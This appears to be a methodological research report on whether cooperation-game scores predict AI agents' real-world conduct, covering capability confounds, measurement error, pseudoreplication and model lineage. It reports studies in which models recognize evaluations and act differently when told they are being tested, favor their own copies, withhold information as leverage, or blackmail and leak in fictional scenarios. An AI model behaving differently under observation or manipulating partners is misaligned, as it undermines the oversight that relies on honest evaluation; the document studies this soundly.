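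The detector was told to look for tests, so these figures measure what a model can recognize, not how often it thinks about being tested. Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test was much rarer, appearing in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment evaluations and 0.018% of those from production.

None of these evaluations was a cooperation game, but a prompt about four anonymous players who each receive 20 tokens looks even less like ordinary work than a coding exercise does. Researchers should therefore assume that current models can recognize such a prompt as a test.

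*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) reports an experiment in which three models chose between work packages that paid different amounts of credit to themselves and to another model. In one condition, the researchers told the models that this was an evaluation, that it would run many times, and that success meant a high average credit. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative. Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for its own copies more than credits for other models.

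The instruction also gave the models a goal, so recognizing the test may not fully explain the change. The direction of the change is still surprising, because one would expect models that recognize a test to be more generous. The effect also varied between models, so recognizing a test could change their ranking as well as their average scores.

Researchers can't rely on a model's responses to show whether it has recognized a test. GLM 5.3 referred to a possible test or simulation in only 46% of its responses even when told that it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 400 responses across all conditions.

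One remedy is to build the test from real records. A researcher could take an order from the marketplace's log, stop where a cheaper offer arrived, and have the agent decide what to do next. The agent would find this harder to recognize as a test than a public goods game. It would also be closer to a work sample, so a study should register separate forecasts from the record-based test and the game, and compare them.

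### Transfer between tests is not deployment

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, the correlation between an agent's rank on known tasks and its rank on new ones. The new tasks could be a random sample held back from the same benchmark, tasks about a different type of machine, or reworded versions of the original tasks. The paper also states in advance which results would refute the proposal.

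Its main evidence comes from the maintenance competition. In the planning track, the correlation between teams' ranks on public and hidden tasks was 0.69 (20 teams). In the execution track it was −0.13 (13 teams), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. Each set had only 11 tasks, so each task was worth 9 points, and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. Scores this coarse would make even a real correlation hard to detect.

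Checks like these are worth doing before an expensive field study. If an agent's contributions in one public goods game don't predict its contributions in a reworded version, they are unlikely to predict its cancellations. But a high correlation between two games doesn't show that either one predicts behavior in the field. In the London study, people's choices were consistent across games but barely predicted whether they helped outside the laboratory.

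The hidden maintenance tasks were also test tasks. Patel and colleagues acknowledge in the proposal that they have no data linking their rankings to results in real deployments, such as how often operators override an agent. In the terms used for hiring tests, they propose a measure of how well scores generalize across tests, but its predictive validity is still unknown.

### How long does a result last?

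A study that scores agents in March, records outcomes until the end of June and appears in September may describe models that many companies have already replaced. OpenAI's data for GPT-5.1, for example, run from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and the data for its successor begin two days later. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) eight weeks later.

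A shorter outcome period helps only when there is enough traffic. Two weeks were enough for OpenAI because it could check 700,000 conversations. A purchasing agent that places 50 orders a week would place 100 in that time, and at a cancellation rate of 5%, only about five would be cancelled.

Conduct can also change while the model stays the same. In the chat study, the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between models, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A marketplace could keep a few unchanged agents running throughout a study. If their cancellations also rise in May, the cause is probably the market rather than a new model.

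The relation between scores and conduct may hold beyond a single forecast. Suppose researchers find that systems scoring ten points higher cancel a fifth fewer orders. They can use this rule to register a forecast for every new version before its release, without adjusting the rule to the new outcomes. If the forecasts beat the previous-rate baseline through several releases, a buyer has some reason to trust the next forecast. If the errors grow with each release, the rule no longer holds, even though the original study was sound.

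## Do cooperation scores add anything to capability scores?

A cooperation score can predict agents' conduct through several releases and still give a buyer no new information, because it may only measure capability. A capable model understands both the game's payoff rule and a contract's delivery terms, so its score and its conduct would be related even if it had no inclination to cooperate. In that case, the buyer could make the same prediction from a published reasoning benchmark.

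To test this explanation, researchers can check whether higher-scoring agents still behave better than lower-scoring agents of equal capability.

### Partial correlation and explained variance

The calculation needs three correlations. Let a be the correlation between the cooperation score and the outcome (say, the share of agreements an agent keeps), b the correlation between capability and the outcome, and c the correlation between the cooperation score and capability. Then:

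partial correlation = (a − b·c) ÷ √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)]

gain in explained variance = (a − b·c)² ÷ (1 − c²)

The product b·c is the correlation that score and outcome would have if capability were the only thing connecting them. Both formulas start by subtracting it.

Suppose a is 0.5, and b and c are both 0.6. The cooperation score alone explains 25% of the variation in the outcome. Since b·c is 0.36, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36) ÷ 0.64 = 0.22. Capability alone explains 36% of the variation, and adding the cooperation score raises this to 39%. If the share of agreements kept has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, adding the score reduces the typical forecast error from 4.0 points to 3.9.

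A relation this weak is also hard to detect. A researcher needs about 160 agent systems for an 80% chance of finding it.

Adjusting for capability can also strengthen the correlation between a cooperation score and later behavior, because able agents may be better at finding profitable ways to cheat. Suppose capability correlates −0.4 with keeping agreements and 0.6 with the game score, while the game score correlates only 0.1 with keeping agreements. After controlling for capability, the correlation between the game score and keeping agreements is 0.46. A researcher who looked only at the unadjusted correlation would have discarded a useful score.

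### When the capability measure is noisy

These formulas assume that the benchmark measures capability without error. Suppose capability alone drives both the cooperation score and the agents' conduct, and its true correlation with each is 0.6. Score and conduct then correlate 0.36, and adjusting for true capability would reduce this to zero. But if the capability benchmark has a reliability of 0.7, its correlations with both shrink to 0.6 × √0.7 ≈ 0.502. The partial correlation is then (0.36 − 0.252) ÷ (1 − 0.252) ≈ 0.14, so the cooperation score appears to add predictive information even though it contains only capability and noise.

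Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation is 0.49 in 120 simulated observations. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the relation, but adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a partial correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the ratings, they found a false relation 92% of the time.

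Larger samples make this error more likely because they make it easier to detect any correlation, including a false one. The leftover correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant about 9% of the time with 20 agent systems and about 82% of the time with 400.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend statistical models that allow for measurement error. A researcher who doesn't know how reliable the capability measure is can repeat the analysis under several assumptions. In the earlier example, where the partial correlation was 0.22, the results are:

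| Assumed reliability of the capability measure | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 0.72 | 0.00 |

The conclusion therefore depends on whether the benchmark's reliability is closer to 0.9 or to 0.7. A more reliable capability measure is always worth having, because improving only that measure always shrinks the false correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common when reliability was moderate, but Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* that this pattern arises only because the earlier calculation gave both measures the same reliability.

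Repeated runs alone don't make a benchmark a good control. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists errors that repetition can't remove, such as wrong answer keys and test questions that leaked into training data. Combining many benchmarks helps with some of these errors, but Kearns found that the resulting capability factor is often a proxy for model size.

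The choice of capability measure can matter more than the cooperation score. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) replaced a general intelligence index with each model's average score when working alone, which raised the explained variance in cross-validation from 37.3% to 41.3%. This 4-point gain is larger than the 3 points the cooperation score added in the example. However, the average scores came from the same six benchmarks as the results they helped to predict, so some of the improvement may be due to this overlap.

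*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) avoids such overlap by measuring a model's capability in different task domains from those used to measure its gain from collaboration. If the same tasks were used for both, a model that happened to do badly when working alone would have its capability underestimated and its gain overestimated, so weak models would seem to benefit more even if they didn't. A marketplace study should likewise measure capability on tasks outside the marketplace.

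### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Concern about this problem in AI safety goes back to *Safetywashing* by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, a weighted sum with weights chosen to spread the models' scores as much as possible. This score captured 71% of the variation in the results. They then correlated the models' ranks on it with their ranks on various safety benchmarks.

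Some benchmarks that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so MT-Bench was as closely related to capability as many capability tests are. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

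Studies that use cooperation games should also report how strongly scores correlate with capability, but that correlation doesn't settle whether a score is redundant. If a score correlated 0.79 with capability and 0.6 with the outcome, and capability correlated 0.5 with the outcome, adding the score to capability would still explain another 11 percentage points of the variance in the outcome. A score that doesn't correlate with capability may not correlate with anything else either.

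### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) also measured outcomes. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. Their capability measure combined two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA. They measured three outcomes outside the safety benchmarks: success at 40 customer service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and safe responses to 50 forbidden requests in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

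Capability correlated 0.60 with task success, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. The table shows how safety scores on the three benchmarks that most models completed correlated with outcomes, after adjusting for capability. The 95% intervals come from resampling by developer, keeping each developer's models together because they tend to be alike.

| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
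|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge: recognizing harmless behavior | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) |
| InjecAgent: ignoring planted instructions | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) |
| AgentHarm: not completing harmful tasks | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) |

Eight of the nine intervals include zero, but most also include correlations above 0.5. With 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation was about 0.62 or larger. If it was 0.4, the chance was about 35%. These results therefore don't show that the safety scores add nothing, and Wang and colleagues don't claim they do.

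The one clear relation, 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreaks, is less impressive than it looks because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. This is like predicting contributions in one public goods game from contributions in another. Two models also lacked AgentHarm results, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90.

MMLU and GPQA also don't measure planning or tool use, so differences in those skills still affect the adjusted correlations. AgentHarm makes this worse by counting a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which gives incompetent agents better safety scores. A cooperation game has the same flaw if it scores an agent as cooperative after a failed attempt to exploit its partner.

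Capability doesn't determine whether models blackmail or leak. Among the more capable models in an expanded sample, the share of decisions without either ranged from 1% to 100%, which leaves plenty of variation for a good measure of disposition to explain.

### Do more capable models cooperate more?

Strategic skill and cooperation seem to vary separately in Affonso's tests of 25 models. The models were similar in coordination and depth of strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size or reasoning ability did.

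For some developers, however, the larger models cooperated more. Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its four larger models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, compared with 6% or less for the small GPT-5 models. A single correlation across all 25 models could hide these patterns. Affonso's results also don't show whether the scores predict anything in deployment, and knowing a model's developer might be nearly as useful to a buyer as knowing its score.

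Some games can't separate models. In *CoopEval* (2026), every modern model, large or small, defected throughout the unmodified social dilemmas. A score that is zero for every model can't improve any forecast. The models' results differed when the researchers added mechanisms that make cooperation advantageous, but *CoopEval* presents these results as a signal of reasoning ability directed at cooperation, so they would need an especially careful comparison with capability scores.

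*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested groups of ten copies of the same model in a setting where they lost nothing by sharing information. Over 20 rounds, the copies worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other copies. Software that always requested information, shared it and submitted tasks at the first opportunity completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models, the correlation between capability and tasks completed was 0.16 (p = 0.71), and the paper concludes from this that capability doesn't predict cooperation.

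Eight models are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so capability could strongly help or strongly hurt. The capability measure is also questionable because it is the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a measure of alignment.

The number of completed tasks also depends on both willingness to cooperate and skill. To separate them, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, and the agents decided whether to share. In the other, software answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their work. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of perfect play.

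| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests sharing) | Sharing automated (tests skill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

In these eight models, the skill column explains about 30% of the variation in the original results, and adding the sharing column raises this to about 83%. A disposition measure that improved prediction this much for deployed agents would be very valuable. But all three columns come from the same game, and two predictors can easily overfit eight cases.

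The sharing column may not measure willingness alone. When requests were automated, o3-mini had less to do, yet its output fell from 50% to 17%, and it submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have completed, down from 95%. The number of requests may have overwhelmed it. There is stronger evidence that o3 was unwilling to share. It explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private reasoning entries, compared with 0.1% for o3-mini. A small payment for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output but raised o3-mini's by only 20%.

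### When skill is part of cooperating

To be a good partner, an agent needs skills as well as willingness. It has to remember agreements, work out what its partner needs and notice misunderstandings. A reasoning benchmark probably measures some of these skills, so adjusting for capability removes their contribution from the cooperation score, even if they are part of what makes an agent cooperative.

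A researcher can't tell from the correlations whether this has happened. Zoh and colleagues point out that the same statistical test applies whether the control variable is a common cause, a step in the causal chain, or a competing predictor. Suppose training on cooperative tasks teaches a model to plan better, and better planning helps it keep agreements. The partial correlation controlling for planning ability would be small because the analysis removed one way the training worked. It would be equally small if planning ability produced both the high game score and the good conduct.

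The right adjustment depends on the claim. A buyer who already has capability scores should adjust for them, whatever the causes, because they only want to know whether the games improve the forecast. A buyer without capability scores can use the unadjusted relation. A researcher who claims that a game measures disposition should control only for whether the agent understood that game. For example, the researcher could ask each agent which choice has the higher payoff and what its partner would receive, then compare only the agents that answered correctly. This would remove differences caused by misreading the payoff rule but keep those caused by skill at keeping track of promises.

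Studies should report three correlations, one unadjusted, one adjusted for understanding of the game, and one adjusted for general capability. If only the last is near zero, the game may still measure something real, but a buyer with a good capability benchmark has little reason to pay for it.

### Forecasting agents the formula has not seen

A statistically significant coefficient for the cooperation score is weak evidence that the score improves forecasts. With enough data, a relation too small to be useful can still be significant. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* explains that when researchers keep only the significant predictors, they also tend to overestimate the coefficients, because some predictors reached significance partly by chance.

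Explained variance has a similar problem, since it never falls when a researcher adds a predictor to the same data. If capability explains 36% of the variation among 20 agent systems, adding a column of random numbers will raise that figure by about 3.6 percentage points on average, which is more than the real gain of 3 points in the earlier example.

A better test uses agents that played no part in fitting the formula. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, describes fitting a model with and without a predictor and comparing performance. For AI agents, a researcher could:

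1. Set aside one agent system.
2. Fit two forecasting formulas to the others, one using capability alone and one using capability and the cooperation score.
3. Forecast the conduct of the system left out with each formula.
4. Repeat this for every system and compare the average errors.

Adding random numbers to the formula usually makes its forecasts worse in this test. Adding a real but weak predictor also makes them worse when there are too few systems to estimate its effect. That is the right result for a buyer who has to rely on the estimate. The systems left out should differ from the rest as much as future systems will. If the formula was fitted using three versions of an agent, forecasting the fourth is easy, so a researcher should leave out all versions together.

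Few AI studies have made this comparison. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) left out one model at a time and found only small changes from adding measures to a benchmark score. It covered six models and gave no uncertainty intervals, so it could not establish a reliable advantage. The earlier study of AI science teams controls for capability, but its outcome is performance in a simulated workflow.

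Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated models' propensities, such as risk aversion, on one benchmark and found that they predicted behavior on held-out tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted behavior better than either did alone. But the researchers had deliberately pushed the models toward one extreme or the other of each propensity and had written easy tasks in which capability would matter little, and both choices favor the propensity measure. Deployed agents probably differ less in their propensities and face harder tasks, so a cooperation score would have to improve forecasts under less favorable conditions.

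## How much can be learned from a few dozen related models?

A marketplace could record a million orders, but the agents placing them probably run on a few dozen language models, many of them related. Testing whether higher-scoring agents behave better requires comparing agents with one another, so the sample size is the number of agents. A million orders placed by ten agents provide only ten observations for this test.

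### A million orders, ten agents

Suppose ten purchasing agents run on ten different models, and their contributions in a public goods game correlate at 0.3 with the share of orders they honor. Each agent cancels about 5% of its orders. The table shows what changes as the agents place more orders.

| Orders per agent | Margin of error for one agent's cancellation rate | 95% interval for the correlation, counting agents | 95% interval, wrongly counting orders |
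|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 points | −0.41 to 0.78 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 points | −0.41 to 0.78 | 0.294 to 0.306 |
| 100,000 | ±0.1 points | −0.41 to 0.78 | 0.298 to 0.302 |

More orders make the estimate of each agent's cancellation rate more precise, but there are still only ten agents. The correct interval therefore stays the same, and it includes both a moderate negative relation and a strong positive one. A researcher who enters the number of orders as the sample size will report near certainty.

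Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) traces one form of it to Hurlbert, who warned against pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from separate units. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyzes them as if they came from 1,000 participants. Answers from fresh sessions can be independent samples of what that model might say. But they all come from the same trained network, so if the model is unusual, all 1,000 answers reflect that.

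Planning a study can go wrong in the same way. In an earlier guide to such research, Lin warns that models' answers vary much less than people's, so a standard sample-size formula based on the models' variation will give far too few observations. Lin recommends counting statistically independent units instead.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If a researcher wants to know whether one agent cancels more often after a cheaper offer arrives, 100,000 orders from that agent are very informative. But those orders provide little evidence about whether agents with higher game scores cancel less.

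### How many models are enough?

The table shows how many independent models a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% significance level. It also shows the chance of detection with 15 and with 41 models.

| True correlation | Models needed for an 80% chance | Chance with 15 models | Chance with 41 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | about 400 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.3 | about 85 | 19% | 48% |
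| 0.5 | 29 | 48% | 92% |

The first row uses the average correlation between people's choices in games and their behavior outside the laboratory. If cooperation scores predict agents' behavior no better than that, researchers would need more models than they are likely to find.

With 41 models, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.56, so the score could be useless or could predict conduct better than most hiring tests predict job performance. A correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant at this sample size. If the true correlation is 0.14, any significant positive correlation found in 41 models will be at least twice the true value.

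Fifteen models can still be enough to test a claim of strong correlation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ranked 15 models by nine measures of persuasiveness and tested whether the rankings agreed. The standard error was about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero, small enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. The study also repeated the analysis with one model left out at a time (the jackknife) to estimate how much the result depends on the choice of models. A study of cooperation scores could do the same, but with 15 models it could not distinguish a correlation of 0.14 from one of 0.3.

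These calculations assume that the models are unrelated. A researcher who is short of models could add older versions, smaller versions, or agents that different companies built on the same model, but each would add less information than an unrelated model.

### Detecting lineage

Models can be related in several ways. A developer may fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new data), shrink it, or distill it, which means training a new model on its outputs. Two developers may train on much the same data. Some models counted as different are the same network run in two modes. For example, the 41 models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* include pairs with identical weights (the numbers a network learns in training), where one model in each pair reasons at length before it answers.

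Developers often don't disclose a model's ancestry, but researchers can estimate it from the model's outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They gave each model the same 128 fragments of text, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. For two models, they calculated:

similarity = Σ(P₁ × P₂) ÷ √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

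P₁ and P₂ are the shares of the two models' samples that begin with a given continuation, and the sums run over all fragments and continuations. The distance between the models is −ln(similarity).

Suppose a fragment has two possible continuations. Model A chooses them 70% and 30% of the time, model B 60% and 40%, and model C 10% and 90%. A and B have a similarity of 0.98 and a distance of 0.02, while A and C have a similarity of 0.49 and a distance of 0.71, so A and B are more likely to be related.

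The choice of fragments matters because a fragment that almost every model continues in the same way, such as "May the force be with", can't separate them. Yax and colleagues took fragments from recent mathematics and programming texts, applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models, and mostly recovered the known families. The method needs only 4,096 short queries per model, few enough for a validation study.

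When the weights are public, researchers can test directly whether two models share an ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that reordering a network's internal units, along with their connections, doesn't change its behavior. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's order, but in two networks trained from different random starting weights, matching units are in unrelated positions. The test therefore checks whether the units of two models line up better than they would by chance.

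Zhu and colleagues examined 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model further trained on 750 billion tokens (pieces of text). They also developed a version for models that have different architectures or whose owners have tried to disguise their origin.

However, Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random numbers, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Such models could easily cooperate similarly. A validation study should therefore use output distances as well as weight tests, and record which developer made each model. Output distances are also limited, since two models that continue mathematical texts similarly may still treat trading partners differently.

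### What related models are worth

The loss of information depends on how alike related models are in two respects: their game scores, and the part of their conduct that the scores don't explain (the residual). For the slope of a line that predicts conduct from game scores, the usual approximation is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρₑ

effective sample size = number of models ÷ design effect

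Here m is the number of models per family, and ρₓ and ρₑ are the within-family correlations of the scores and the residuals. Each correlation is 0 when values from the same family are no more alike than values from different families, and 1 when all values within a family are identical.

The formula multiplies the two correlations because related models must be alike in both score and outcome to distort the slope. Suppose a developer's models all cancel few orders, for reasons unrelated to cooperation. If their game scores are spread out, this advantage affects high and low scorers equally and hardly changes the slope, but if all their scores are high, it looks like an effect of the score.

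The 41 models mentioned above come from 12 families. The average family has 3.4 members, but sizes range from one model to ten in the Qwen3 family. When family sizes are unequal, m should be the size of the family that an average *model* belongs to, which is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of models. Here that is 211 ÷ 41, or about 5.1. If both within-family correlations are 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4.1 × 0.25 = 2.0, so the 41 models provide about as much information as 20 unrelated ones. Using the simple average of 3.4 would give 26.

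Nobody has measured these correlations for cooperation scores and deployed conduct, so the next table tries several values.

| ρₓ (scores) | ρₑ (residuals) | Design effect | Effective number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any value | 0 | 1.0 | 41 | −0.01 to 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
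| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 15 | −0.25 to 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 11 | −0.37 to 0.76 |

The effective number also depends on how families are defined. Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 count as separate families among the 12, as do Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Combining successive generations gives nine lineages, the largest with 15 models. With both correlations at 0.5, this reduces the effective number from 20 to 14.

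The same formula applies to repeated measurements of one model. The 41-model study analyzes 3,473 combinations of model and task condition, about 85 per model. A model's game scores are the same in all its conditions, so ρₓ is 1. The published equation for the task outcomes has no term for other factors that make one model's results similar. If the residuals of one model's conditions correlate at only 0.2, the design effect is about 18, and the intervals for the game scores should be roughly four times as wide as the published ones.

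### Nine judges, two votes

A much bleaker figure comes from research on AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

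effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because the formula limits their combined value to 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6 independent votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a similar loss on a different task, where five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

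These results matter for a study that uses a panel of models to decide whether agents broke their agreements. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

Kohli's formula doesn't give the effective sample size for a correlation between game scores and conduct. With 41 models and an average correlation of 0.39, it would give about 2.5, which is too few to learn anything from. The formula applies to an average of judges' votes on the same item, where averaging can't remove a mistake that every judge makes. A validation study compares models with each other. If a confusing contract makes every agent cancel three more orders in a hundred, the average cancellation rate rises, but the slope relating cancellations to game scores stays the same. Similarity between models can distort the slope only if some models share it and others don't, and the models that share it also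 have similar game scores.

The judges study does give a reason to distrust family labels. Errors correlated almost as strongly between families (about 0.39) as within them (about 0.44). The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from competing developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 votes, slightly less than the full panel of nine. Kohli attributes this to the best judges failing on the same hard items. The study covers only tasks with fixed answers, and models may differ more in how they treat trading partners. Still, a researcher can't assume that choosing one model per developer gives an independent sample.

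### What linguists do about related languages

Linguists have the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem, because languages inherit features from common ancestors. Jäger's *Computational Typology* (2026) shows how much the choice of remedy can matter. Across 1,182 languages, the correlation between the number of speakers and the number of distinct sounds is 0.39, and an analysis that treats the languages as independent gives a narrow interval of 0.34 to 0.44.

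Jäger then added a term for each language family, which separates differences between families from differences within them. The correlation between families was 0.58, but within families it was −0.07. Within a family, then, languages with more speakers don't tend to have more sounds. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably geography combined with historical accidents, produced the overall correlation.

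Cooperation scores could mislead in the same way. Suppose one developer's models all score high in games, and the developer sells mainly to well-funded firms that rarely need to cancel orders. Another developer's models score low, and its customers are struggling start-ups. The scores would predict cancellations across the whole market, but not which of two models from the same developer would have more of them.

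*Family-level terms* can reveal this, but they treat all relatives as equally close. In Jäger's example, they assume that Spanish is as similar to Portuguese as to Greek. For AI models, they would treat two modes of one network as no more closely related than two models of very different sizes in the same family. Families with a single member add nothing to the within-family comparison. The relation between families, which may be what a buyer choosing a developer cares about, is estimated from very few cases. With 12 family averages, a correlation of 0.58 has an interval from 0.01 to 0.87.

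*Phylogenetic models* use the whole family tree and expect two languages to be less similar the farther apart they are on it. They can estimate a relation that family terms leave uncertain. In another of Jäger's examples, languages that attach prefixes to words also tend to use prepositions. A model with family terms alone gave an interval of −0.67 to 0.98 for the correlation within families, while a model with the tree estimated it at 0.35, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.62.

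Distances from PhyloLM could supply such a tree for AI models. But a tree gives each model one parent, whereas a developer can distill a model from several others or train it on text that competing models wrote. Languages similarly borrow from their neighbors, which Jäger's models also leave out. Jäger's tree, built from word lists, kept only 59 of 84 larger language families together, so a tree of models is likely to contain errors too. Jäger also had 422 languages for the study of prefixes and prepositions, while a few dozen models may be too few to estimate how quickly similarity declines with distance. A researcher should therefore repeat the analysis with several plausible trees and report whether the answer changes.

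### Leaving out lineages and other remedies

A researcher can also test forecasts on model families left out of the analysis. Yax and colleagues did this when predicting benchmark scores from distances between models, because scores within a family can be highly correlated. With 12 families, the researcher would forecast each family's conduct using a formula fitted to the other 11. If the formula works only when the data include close relatives of the tested model, its accuracy comes from identifying the model's family.

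Leaving out one family at a time gives only 12 tests, however many models there are, and leaving out Qwen3 removes a quarter of the sample. The researcher should list each family's error, since an average over models would depend heavily on Qwen3. The test is also stricter than some buyers need. A company replacing one version of a model with the next wants to know how well the formula predicts new models from a family already in the sample.

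*Few-cluster corrections* address a problem with standard methods for grouped data, which estimate uncertainty from the variation between groups and underestimate it when there are few. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that these methods need about 50 groups. They note that with panels of 11 to 20 models, each treated as a group, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

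One common correction, the wild cluster bootstrap, creates thousands of artificial datasets by randomly flipping the signs of all of a family's residuals together. It then checks how often a relation as strong as the real one appears in them by chance. Twelve families allow 4,096 patterns of flips, but five allow only 32, so a two-sided test with five families can't reach a p-value below about 0.06. This kind of correction makes false alarms rarer, but it can't add information, and it is less dependable when one family is much larger than the rest.

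The easiest remedy is to limit the claim to the models tested. A marketplace with ten agents can report that, from April to June, the higher scorers among them cancelled fewer orders. A million orders do help support this claim, because the only uncertainty is in each agent's own score and cancellation rate. Kohli takes this approach with the nine judges, and states that the interval covers uncertainty about the items but not about which judges took part. A limited claim is useful to a buyer choosing among those ten agents this month, but it gives no reason to trust an eleventh agent's score.

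### Making models that differ

Researchers can train or prompt versions of one base model to be more or less cooperative instead of searching for more models. Each version would then play the games and do the same marketplace work. If the versions that contribute more in the games also cancel fewer orders, the training or prompting affects both behaviors.

This design removes several problems. All versions share the same ancestry and have similar capability, provided training doesn't damage it. Researchers can give every version the same tools and assign partners at random. They also decide how much the versions differ, so they don't depend on the range among models already on the market.

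*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) built a family of this kind for a different purpose. It fine-tuned 20 versions of Qwen2.5-7B that differed in ways chosen in advance: four sets of training data, two training lengths, two settings for how much of the model could change, and repeated runs with different random seeds. The 20 versions form 190 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each version appears in 19 of them. The analysis accounted for this overlap and for all versions answering the same questions.

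Pseudoreplication can also occur in a controlled experiment. Suppose researchers write two sets of training examples, one cooperative and one selfish, and train ten versions of a model on each. The 20 versions can show that these two sets have different effects, but not that cooperative training in general has the effect, because the researchers tested only one cooperative set. The difference may come from something incidental, such as the selfish set containing more about cancelling contracts. Several independently written sets of each kind would make the result much more convincing.

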